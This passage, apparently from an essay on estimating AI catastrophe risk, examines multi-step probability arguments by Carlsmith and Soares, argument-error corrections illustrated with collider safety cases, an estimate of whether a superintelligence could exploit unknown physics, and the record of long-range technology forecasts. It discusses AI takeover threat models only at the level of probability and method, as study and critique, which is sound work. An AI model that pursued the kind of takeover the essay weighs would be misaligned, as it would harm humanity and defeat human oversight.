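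The evidence that Carlsmith's numbers drifted towards the middle is mixed. In an appendix he compressed the argument into three steps, which would have given 12.5 per cent if he had put each at 50 per cent. He put them at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which gives about 5 per cent, the same as the longer version. However, he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, and he was used to thinking in terms of the longer one. Soares tried both versions and got 77 per cent with three steps and 69 per cent with six. The effect appeared even though he was trying to avoid it, but it was far too small to explain the gap between his answer and Carlsmith's.

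A list of steps also leaves out other ways of reaching the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound because someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares thinks the choice of which outcome to divide into steps matters more, and illustrates this by dividing survival into steps instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers deal with it competently. Someone who gave these steps probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would put survival at 22.5 per cent and catastrophe at 77.5 per cent, although the numbers for each step look as moderate as Carlsmith's.

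Carlsmith answers that survival doesn't strictly require all three. That seems right, since people might solve an easy problem in ten years, but catastrophe doesn't strictly require all six of his premises either. Writing out both versions can show a forecaster that she has more thinking to do, as when she gets 5 per cent from one and 77.5 per cent from the other.

Some predictions come true only if many things go a particular way. Carlsmith's example is the prediction that lightning will hit you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who refused to multiply the probabilities of these events would overestimate how likely the prediction is.

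### Why detailed stories seem probable

People often make the opposite mistake when they don't multiply. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, students read a description of Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This mistake, called the *conjunction fallacy*, can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Conjunction Fallacy in Business Decisions*, a guide for managers, uses the fallacy to explain why business plans that depend on many conditions seem more achievable than they are.

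Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave answers about three times as high, although their scenario required the same break in relations and an invasion as well.

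A story about how an AI defeats humanity can affect readers in the same way. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that theirs would happen exactly as told, but a reader who finds it convincing may be reacting to the details. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also worried that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned about the subject.

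### Redrawing the steps

The final probability can depend on how the argument is divided into steps, even for someone with no opinion about any of them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne described four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people might ban the research, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people might detect and disable systems whose goals would. Disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the probability of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent.

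Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, keeps the 50 per cent but looks more closely at how people would detect and disable dangerous systems. One way is to use other AI systems as guards, but this fails if people have already failed to give AI acceptable goals, because the guards need such goals too. He therefore cuts the chance that detection works from 50 per cent to 25, which raises the probability of disaster to 9.4 per cent. He calls this an increase of roughly 33 per cent, but it is 50. If he also counts a ban on research as a kind of oversight, the probability is 10.4 per cent.

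Grossi then adds a fifth layer for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If it too has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the probability of disaster falls to 3.1 per cent. If it instead contains four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing, the probability is 0.39 per cent. His highest answer is 27 times his lowest, though he uses no new evidence about AI to get from one to the other.

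One objection to his upward revision is that the original 50 per cent for detection was already supposed to assume that people had failed to give AI acceptable goals, so there was nothing left to subtract. Anyone who still wants to subtract something hadn't really imagined that failure, which is the same complaint Soares makes. The extra layer is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how many unknown ways of surviving there are. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give a single probability of disaster, only one that depends on what we assume about that layer.

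He adds that protections can interfere with each other. If a ban on research slowed the field but failed to stop it, people might have outdated methods for controlling a powerful AI when one arrived. Any model that divides the problem into layers that simply work or fail would not represent this interaction properly.

### When the argument itself is flawed

An incomplete list of steps is one of many ways an argument can go wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for all of them at once. Let X be the event and A the argument about it. The argument is either sound or flawed, so

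P(X) = P(X and A sound) + P(X and A flawed)

Applying the multiplication rule to each part gives

P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A flawed) × P(A flawed)

A risk report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this comes from the chance of a flaw, so the total would barely change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

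The hardest number to estimate is the probability of X if the argument is flawed. Discovering a flaw leaves us with whatever we would have believed without the argument. It doesn't make the opposite conclusion likely, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

A critic might object that this reasoning would also count against dropping a pencil, because nobody has an infallible argument that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, which is much like Hansson's test of alternative effects. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million still makes the overall risk about one in ten million.

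### The safety of colliders

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started up in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. An influential paper put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the paper calculated.

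The safety case did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that however common such disasters were, all observers would find that their own planet had survived. They corrected for this by using the date of the Earth's formation, because if disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Experts had overlooked the gap for years, but correcting for it did not change the conclusion that the collider was safe.

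The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that a collision would create a tiny black hole that grew until it swallowed the Earth. In theory, such a black hole would evaporate, and Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, expected this to happen before it reached the walls of the detector. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, the official safety report from 2003 had relied on evaporation. But nobody had seen a black hole evaporate, and some physicists hoped to use the collider to find out whether they do.

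Cosmic rays, energetic particles from space, have always struck the Earth, which is evidence for the collider's safety that doesn't depend on black holes evaporating. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider two beams meet head-on, so a black hole could be slow enough to stay.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this difference in 2008. If dangerous black holes had an electric charge, the Earth would have stopped even the fast ones and been destroyed. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating, which is unlikely because the two processes are closely related. Even then, it might take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to grow. If it could grow quickly, cosmic rays would also have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs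 and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. Astronomers can see such stars that are much too old for this to be happening.

Together, the three arguments make a much better safety case than any one of them alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument from evaporation has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the argument from charge 1 in 10, and the argument from stars 1 in 100. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake common to all three, the total rises to about 1 in 1,000.

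The collider arguments were not entirely independent. They share some theory, and Mangano was one of the five people who wrote the 2008 official review, which relied on his paper. *The Black Hole Case* also notes that the paper's argument depended on eight particular white dwarfs, and that the official review went considerably further than the paper. A committee at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, then called the review "proof". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A calculation might give a probability that low if everything in it is right, but no argument about black holes is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

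Ord and colleagues worked out how reliable the safety case must be. If the most we would accept is 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw in the case is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought assuming this without further argument would be overly bold.

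That seems too strict. Even if the safety case had a flaw, the collider would still have to produce black holes to cause a disaster, and they would have to be stable, uncharged, slow and quick to grow. Its detectors have found no black holes in the sixteen years since it began high-energy collisions. The Earth's survival over those years is weaker evidence, for the reason that Tegmark and Bostrom gave. A very small risk remains, which nobody can calculate because it comes from mistakes nobody has noticed. A more powerful collider also needs a new analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, did one for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy, and used astronomical evidence to rule out stable black holes with an electric charge.

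### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate roughly how often arguments are flawed. Journals retract about 6 biomedical papers in 100,000, but according to one statistical model, the figure would be between 100 and 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospitals, where staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Physicists are probably better at arithmetic and have longer to check it, but they are unlikely to be thousands of times more reliable.

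Physicists have been overconfident even when measuring simple quantities. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old values of physical constants with later, more precise ones, and found that the stated margins of error had often been too small. In 1941, for example, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 km/s, give or take 4. The correct figure is about 299,792, so the error was four times the margin. Several measurements from the 1930s had agreed closely with the wrong value, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake.

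The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in March 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but it supplied much of the explosion's energy. Their general theory was adequate, but their model left out an important reaction. Errors of this kind don't always make the outcome more dangerous. Five weeks later, another bomb in the same series, Koon, yielded about 0.1 megatons when its designers expected 1.

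Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows how hard it can be to tell which part of an argument failed. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as hot rock at a uniform temperature T and had cooled by conduction ever since. The longer it cools, the more slowly the temperature rises with depth near the surface. If it now rises by G degrees per metre, the age is

t = T² / (πκG²)

where κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. In 1862 this gave him about 100 million years. Later he assumed a lower starting temperature and preferred 20 to 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

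Ord and colleagues blame Kelvin's underestimate of the Earth's age on radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside and was unknown when he made his calculation. But in 1895, a year before radioactivity was discovered, Kelvin's former assistant John Perry found a bigger problem. If the deep interior could flow, or conducted heat better than the surface rocks, it would keep supplying heat from below, and the temperature near the surface would fit a much greater age. Perry calculated an age of 2 or 3 billion years. Adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's solid Earth would barely have changed Kelvin's answer, because heat from deep rock takes too long to reach the surface by conduction. The main fault was therefore in Kelvin's model, and Perry could find it without new physics.

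Kelvin also calculated how long the Sun could have shone by slowly contracting, and again got tens of millions of years. That calculation failed because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which really was unknown at the time. His two arguments supported each other, but were wrong for different reasons.

These cases make it hard to believe that a new argument about an unfamiliar subject has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. But we can't use them to work out how often careful arguments fail, since people remember them because the arguments failed.

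### A worked estimate for unknown physics

We can apply the formula to the four-premise argument that a superintelligence would exploit unknown fundamental physics. The numbers below are illustrative and conditional on somebody building a superintelligence.

Suppose the credence that physics is incomplete is 0.99. If Carroll's argument about everyday physics is sound, hardly any usable effects remain, so give them 0.001, mainly for exceptions such as a heavy, stable, charged particle. Give an AI a 0.5 chance of finding the effects if they exist. New particles have a mixed record of usefulness (the neutron gave us reactors, while the neutrino has given us nothing practical), so give a technology that matters 0.2. The product is

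0.99 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000.

But the figure of 0.001 assumes that Carroll is right. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that his argument has a serious flaw, and that in that case the credence in usable effects is 0.2. The overall credence in usable effects is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.011

and the final answer rises to 0.11 per cent, about one in 900. More than 90 per cent of this comes from the possibility that Carroll is wrong. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

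| Input | Central value | Range tried | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics is incomplete | 0.99 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.10% to 0.11% |
| Carroll's argument is flawed | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.03% to 0.40% |
| Usable effects exist, if his argument is sound | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.005 | 0.10% to 0.15% |
| Usable effects exist, if it is flawed | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.03% to 0.26% |
| An AI finds them | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.04% to 0.20% |
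| They yield a technology that matters | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.03% to 0.27% |

The chance that Carroll's argument is flawed affects the answer most. Varying it together with the credence in usable effects given a flaw moves the answer from 0.015 to 1 per cent. A better estimate of what his argument implies if it is sound would hardly matter, although it is the only number in the table that physicists could work out from known theory. These results depend on the ranges chosen, and someone who was sure of Carroll's argument but had no idea what an AI could find would get a different table. The answer ranges from about one in 180,000 with every input at its low end to nearly 5 per cent with every input at its high end.

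Soares's objection applies here too. If Carroll is wrong because some new force is fairly strong, that force would also be easier to find and use. Suppose that when his argument is flawed, an AI has a 0.8 chance of finding the effects and they have a 0.5 chance of yielding a technology that matters. The answer then rises from 0.11 to 0.41 per cent.

A low estimate offers little reassurance, because new physics is only one of the routes people worry about. A summary of Soares's replies to Carlsmith lists unknown exploits in physics alongside unlimited hacking ability, nanotechnology and biotechnology. Removing the physics exploits would leave the rest of his argument intact.

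Allowing for argument error raised the estimate here because the estimate started very low. It lowers estimates that start very high, since P(X) lies between the probability if the argument is sound and the probability if it is flawed. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that a superintelligence would exploit unknown physics, because past generations were wrong about what physics allowed. If she thinks that argument has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, and would put the probability at 1 per cent if it were, her credence should be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 67 per cent.

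Moderate estimates usually change much less. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw hardly affects a credence of 10 per cent, but Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent allows very little chance of one. Even if the journalist were certain to die whenever his argument was sound, someone who would put the chance of death at 50 per cent without the argument could reach 99.5 per cent only if they thought the chance of a flaw was 1 per cent or less.

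## The record of long-range technology forecasts

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about probabilities that nobody can check before 2070. But people have been publishing predictions about technology for more than a century, and many of those predictions can now be checked. If those forecasters were usually right, we have some reason to listen to the people who now predict what a superintelligence would build.

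Luke Muehlhauser looked for a record of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which bases some of its grants on guesses about events ten or more years ahead. In 2019 he reported that it was hard to learn much of value from old forecasts. Most of the arguments he found for or against such forecasting consisted of a few predictions that look brilliant or foolish in hindsight, and the more systematic studies shared several faults.

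Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 a forecaster predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody can tell whether the forecaster would have counted it. A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easier to score. The true figure was about 370, so a scorer only has to decide how much error to allow.

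Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so we usually can't tell how well calibrated they were. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if she had given each a 50 per cent chance, but badly overconfident if she had given each 90 per cent. Hardly anyone recorded how likely the events seemed to other people at the time either, so we can't tell how difficult the predictions were. If well-informed contemporaries would have given each event a 5 per cent chance, getting half of them right is very good. If they would have said 60 per cent, it is slightly worse than they would have expected.

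Muehlhauser adds that nobody involved in the best-known long-range studies seems to have gone back to check the forecasts. The forecasters may have expected this, which would have given them little reason to be careful.

### Counting the hits

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

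It takes some detective work to find out how sure Kahn and Wiener had been. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, uses a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener put these at even money, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If the first hundred were likelier than that, each had a probability above 83 per cent. Suppose they gave all of them 0.9. With 45 hits, their average Brier score is

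0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

Someone who knew nothing and said 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

Albright found that about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but outside computing their forecasts were wrong more often than right. Their success in computing therefore gives only limited support to Yudkowsky and Soares's predictions about AI, which include what an AI would do in medicine, manufacturing and space.

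*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found the same advantage for computers and robots, but the data could not explain it. Only two of the nine forecast features tested had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. Experts were best at naming things that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The finding about experts is mildly encouraging for an undated prediction like the limits claim.

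One of the four researchers, Carie Mullins, wrote a related report for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but could verify only 1,055, so the results leave out more than half. Overall, the forecasts were more accurate than uninformed guesses. But the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quotes Fye and colleagues as finding evidence that long-term forecasts did worse than a random guess. Neither comparison is very reliable, because a random guesser's accuracy depends on the range of dates chosen for it. Open Philanthropy reviewed the researchers' version of the random guess and did not find it convincing. Tarsney knows of no data on forecasts of more than a century.

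*The track record of futurists seems fine*, by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, examines predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they had thought about changes as strange as AI but were not famous simply for having been right. Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored their predictions and found that Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time. In a 1964 essay, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs and to read from books, but he wrongly predicted household appliances that ran on radioactive batteries.

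The programmer Dan Luu was harsher. For *Futurist predictions*, he took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that he could not be accused of cherry-picking. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he found their record "overall quite bad" and counts it as evidence against today's long-range predictions too. The two men assessed different forecasters, but neither had a baseline, so it is hard to say whether being right half the time is fine or bad.

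Karnofsky responds to this kind of pessimism by arguing that people now forecasting AI have put far more work into it than the novelists did, using surveys and detailed models. That work may help, but Kahn forecast poorly even though he had an institute with at least 80 research staff and drew on five years of their studies.

Estimates of Ray Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on who judges his predictions. Kurzweil is an inventor who expects people to merge with machines in the 2040s. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from a book he had published a decade earlier, and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the same book into 172 predictions for 2009 and had volunteers judge them. Only about 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions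 for 2019, the figure was about a quarter. The volunteers therefore judged Kurzweil's predictions true a little over half as often when he was looking twice as far ahead.

### Bombs and borders

In a book he co-wrote in 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". By 2022 he could test this on forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

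Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock counted people as experts if they had studied the subject professionally, which gave him 15 experts on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders. The table shows Brier scores averaged over all three periods, and lower scores are better. The last column is the score of someone who knew in advance how often such events would happen and gave that frequency as the probability every time.

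| | Experts | Non-experts | Frequency known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups did better than that benchmark, which is impressive because no real forecaster could have known those frequencies. Expertise made no difference on borders, but the experts were clearly ahead on nuclear weapons. When they gave a country a probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the other group.

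A likely reason is that a country usually spends years building reactors or centrifuges before it has a bomb, and specialists know who is building them. They have less evidence about whether a government will collapse or a neighbour will invade. Predictions about what a superintelligence would discover seem closer to predictions of collapse or invasion, because nobody can inspect its equipment yet.

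The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and they count as five cases because Tetlock asked about two of them in both years. He also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. He and his colleagues present the study as a reason to run better ones, which seems about right.

They also checked whether people's estimates for different periods fitted together. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

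1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A constant risk of 1 per cent a year becomes 63 per cent over a century. Similarly, someone who gives a risk of 10 per cent for the next five years should give 41 per cent for the next 25, unless they expect the danger to fall. Most forecasters who started at 10 per cent or more raised their estimates for the longer period by less than a constant risk would imply. Anyone who gives both a ten-year and a hundred-year figure for AI can use the same calculation to see what they are assuming about the years in between.

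### What experts called impossible

Arthur C. Clarke wrote in 1962 that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. People often quote this rule, known as *Clarke's first law*, against anyone who doubts that a superintelligence could do some astonishing thing.

The most popular examples of mistaken forecasts come from the history of flight. Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in flying by any means except balloons, but he was declining an invitation to join a society and offered no calculation. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb did offer an argument, which was that doubling a flying machine's length while keeping its shape increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry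 twice as much. He concluded that known materials and engines could not produce a machine big enough to carry a person. He was still defending this view in October 1903, two months before the Wright brothers flew.

His geometry was correct, but lift per square metre of wing grows with the square of the speed, so the doubled machine only has to fly about 1.4 times as fast. That takes more power per kilogram of machine, but engines were quickly getting lighter.

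In 1926 the chemist Alexander Bickerton made a similar argument that nobody could reach the Moon. A gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, and a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, so the explosive could not even lift itself. The figures were again right, but a rocket burns most of its fuel low down and doesn't have to lift it all the way, as Tsiolkovsky had shown 23 years earlier. Like Rutherford when he dismissed nuclear energy, Newcomb and Bickerton each showed that one method would fail and wrongly concluded that every method would.

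Clarke's law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, would be more useful if people also remembered the sceptics who were right. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris said it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. It has been right for 251 years, but its decision is rarely quoted. Suppose experts have called 1,000 things impossible and were wrong about 50 of them. If 40 of the mistakes and only 10 of the correct claims become famous, readers will find that 80 per cent of the claims they hear about were wrong, even though only 5 per cent of all 1,000 were.

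These numbers are invented, because measuring the real rate would require a list of impossibility claims compiled before the outcomes were known. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on LessWrong, offers only the impressions of someone who had read a lot of old predictions. The writer thinks that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become feasible, and that futurists judge feasibility much better but often expect things too soon. Fye and colleagues, however, found that their forecasters were as likely to expect things too late as too early. The writer makes an exception for futurists who "grossly violate known physics". Faster-than-light travel falls under that exception, so the post does not support the boldest form of the new-physics claim.

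Asimov later proposed an exception to Clarke's law, suggesting that elderly scientists who reject an idea are probably right if the public has taken it up with great fervour.

### Technologies that never came

People forget failed promises about technology, just as they forget sceptics. Albright's panel gave its worst marks to Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of human hibernation, cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a conference in Geneva that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but 71 years later no fusion power station supplies electricity.

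These failures have different causes. Nobody knows how to make a person hibernate for months, and more intelligence might well help with that. The physics of fusion is well understood and the remaining problem is engineering, so fusion is a good test of the idea that a superintelligence would close such gaps quickly. Nuclear excavation, however, works. In 1962 an American test in Nevada blew a crater nearly 400 metres wide in a fraction of the time diggers would have needed, but it also spread radioactive dust over several states, and the programme ended in the 1970s. Supersonic airliners worked too, and carried passengers for 27 years until Concorde retired in 2003 because it cost too much to run.

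Better engineering could have made either technology cleaner or cheaper. But someone still has to want a technology more than its alternatives, and a calculation of what physics permits doesn't account for that. The claim about limits therefore assumes that a superintelligence will want to push its machines close to the physical limits, or that people will want it to.

### Choosing a reference class

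A forecaster with no theory of her own can start from how often similar things happened in a set of past cases, called a *reference class*. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools, and his team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman asked a member who had seen many such projects how those had gone. He said that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team went on to take eight.

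That reference class was easy to choose because the earlier teams had been doing nearly the same job. People forecasting advanced AI start from very different reference classes.

If AI belongs with transformative technologies, we should expect a lot from it. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 technologies that changed whole economies, from the domestication of plants onwards, and seven of them date from the twentieth century. By that standard, a century without such a technology would be surprising. The list also includes nanotechnology, which they expected to arrive in the twenty-first century. But someone who thinks AI would matter as much as farming or the industrial revolution has only those two precedents in about 10,000 years, a rate of 2 per cent per century.

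Predictions of AI have a poor record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after they were made, and experts' predictions did not differ noticeably from non-experts'. Every prediction whose date had already passed was wrong. Herbert Simon, for example, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

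But these forecasts are all about one event, the arrival of human-level AI. If it arrives in 2040, every forecast of an earlier date will have been wrong, however many there were. The failures are therefore evidence about how well people can predict the date, and only weak evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive. People now also disagree about whether some existing systems already count as human-level AI, so which forecasts failed depends partly on the definition.

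*Predictions of doom*, in the sense of human extinction, have the worst record of all, but as with the particle colliders, nobody would be left to record a correct one. Predictions of smaller disasters avoid this problem because people can survive to check them. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and nothing on that scale happened.

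When a catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability score best. In Tetlock's 1997 group, the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18 per cent. There was no nuclear war, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the experts would have scored worse if there had been one. For rare catastrophes, Tetlock's team prefers a logarithmic score, which penalises a very low probability much more heavily than the Brier score does if the event happens.

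Starting probabilities from these classes range from nearly 1 to nearly 0, partly because the classes apply to different questions. One concerns whether AI will change the world, another whether people can predict when, and another whether it will kill everyone. A person can consistently believe that AI will transform the economy, that this will happen later than enthusiasts expect, and that humanity will survive.

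When several classes answer the same question, one proposed rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. The choice of class can greatly change the estimate, as Tetlock's data show. Of the world's 190 or so states, three became declared nuclear powers between 1997 and 2022, which is less than 2 per cent. Of the 21 candidates on his 1997 list, which left out India, two did, or nearly 10 per cent. For Pakistan we could narrow the class further, to states with a secret weapons programme and a hostile neighbour that already had the bomb. That class describes Pakistan much better but contains hardly any cases to count.

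Yudkowsky's rule is stricter, since he would rely on a reference class only when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as with students who underestimate how long their homework will take. Otherwise, he warns, each side picks the class that suits it and refuses to discuss anything else. A simple precaution is to write down the plausible classes before looking up their frequencies. Tetlock advises forecasters to start with such a frequency and then adjust it for whatever is special about the case.

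Forecasters can also weight several reference classes. Tom Davidson did this for Open Philanthropy in 2021. He compared human-level AI with ambitious scientific goals, transformative technologies and famous mathematical conjectures, among other things, and estimated a probability of about 8 per cent by 2036. He deliberately ignored nearly everything people knew about how AI was progressing, so this estimate was only a starting point, and anyone who has followed the field since should have revised it substantially.

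Mature technologies measured against their physical limits might be a more useful reference class for the limits claim than any of these. The best power stations have come fairly close to their limits, while AI chips and memory cards are still very far from theirs. Engineers seem to get close to a limit when each extra per cent of efficiency saves money on fuel, but not when something else, such as speed or price, matters more.

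### Whether the old patterns will hold

Forecasting from any reference class means assuming that the future will resemble the past in the relevant ways. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly about this assumption, and that technical knowledge cannot settle them. According to the paper, someone who thinks human-level AI is near must believe that intelligence doesn't need biology, that history will keep following its long-run pattern, and that technology will keep improving exponentially.

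The third belief is older than computers. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's version is more careful. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but says a new and steeper curve always takes over, so the total keeps growing exponentially. His main critic, the physicist Theodore Modis, thinks the total is an S-curve too.

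Early data can't easily settle this. An S-curve with a ceiling L and a growth rate k follows

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the time when it reaches half of L. When y has reached a fraction f of the ceiling, the exponential curve that matched its early growth is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − f). At 5 per cent of the ceiling the two differ by only about 5 per cent, which errors of measurement can hide. By the time y is halfway up, the exponential is twice as high, and it takes only a little over four doublings to get from one point to the other.

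Forecasters can just as easily see a ceiling too early. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the share of Americans online and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the present figure at around 92 per cent.

Some economists estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to produce new ideas at the same rate. A sceptic can extend that trend and predict stagnation. But AI might supply the extra effort, in which case the claim that progress will accelerate could be true even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

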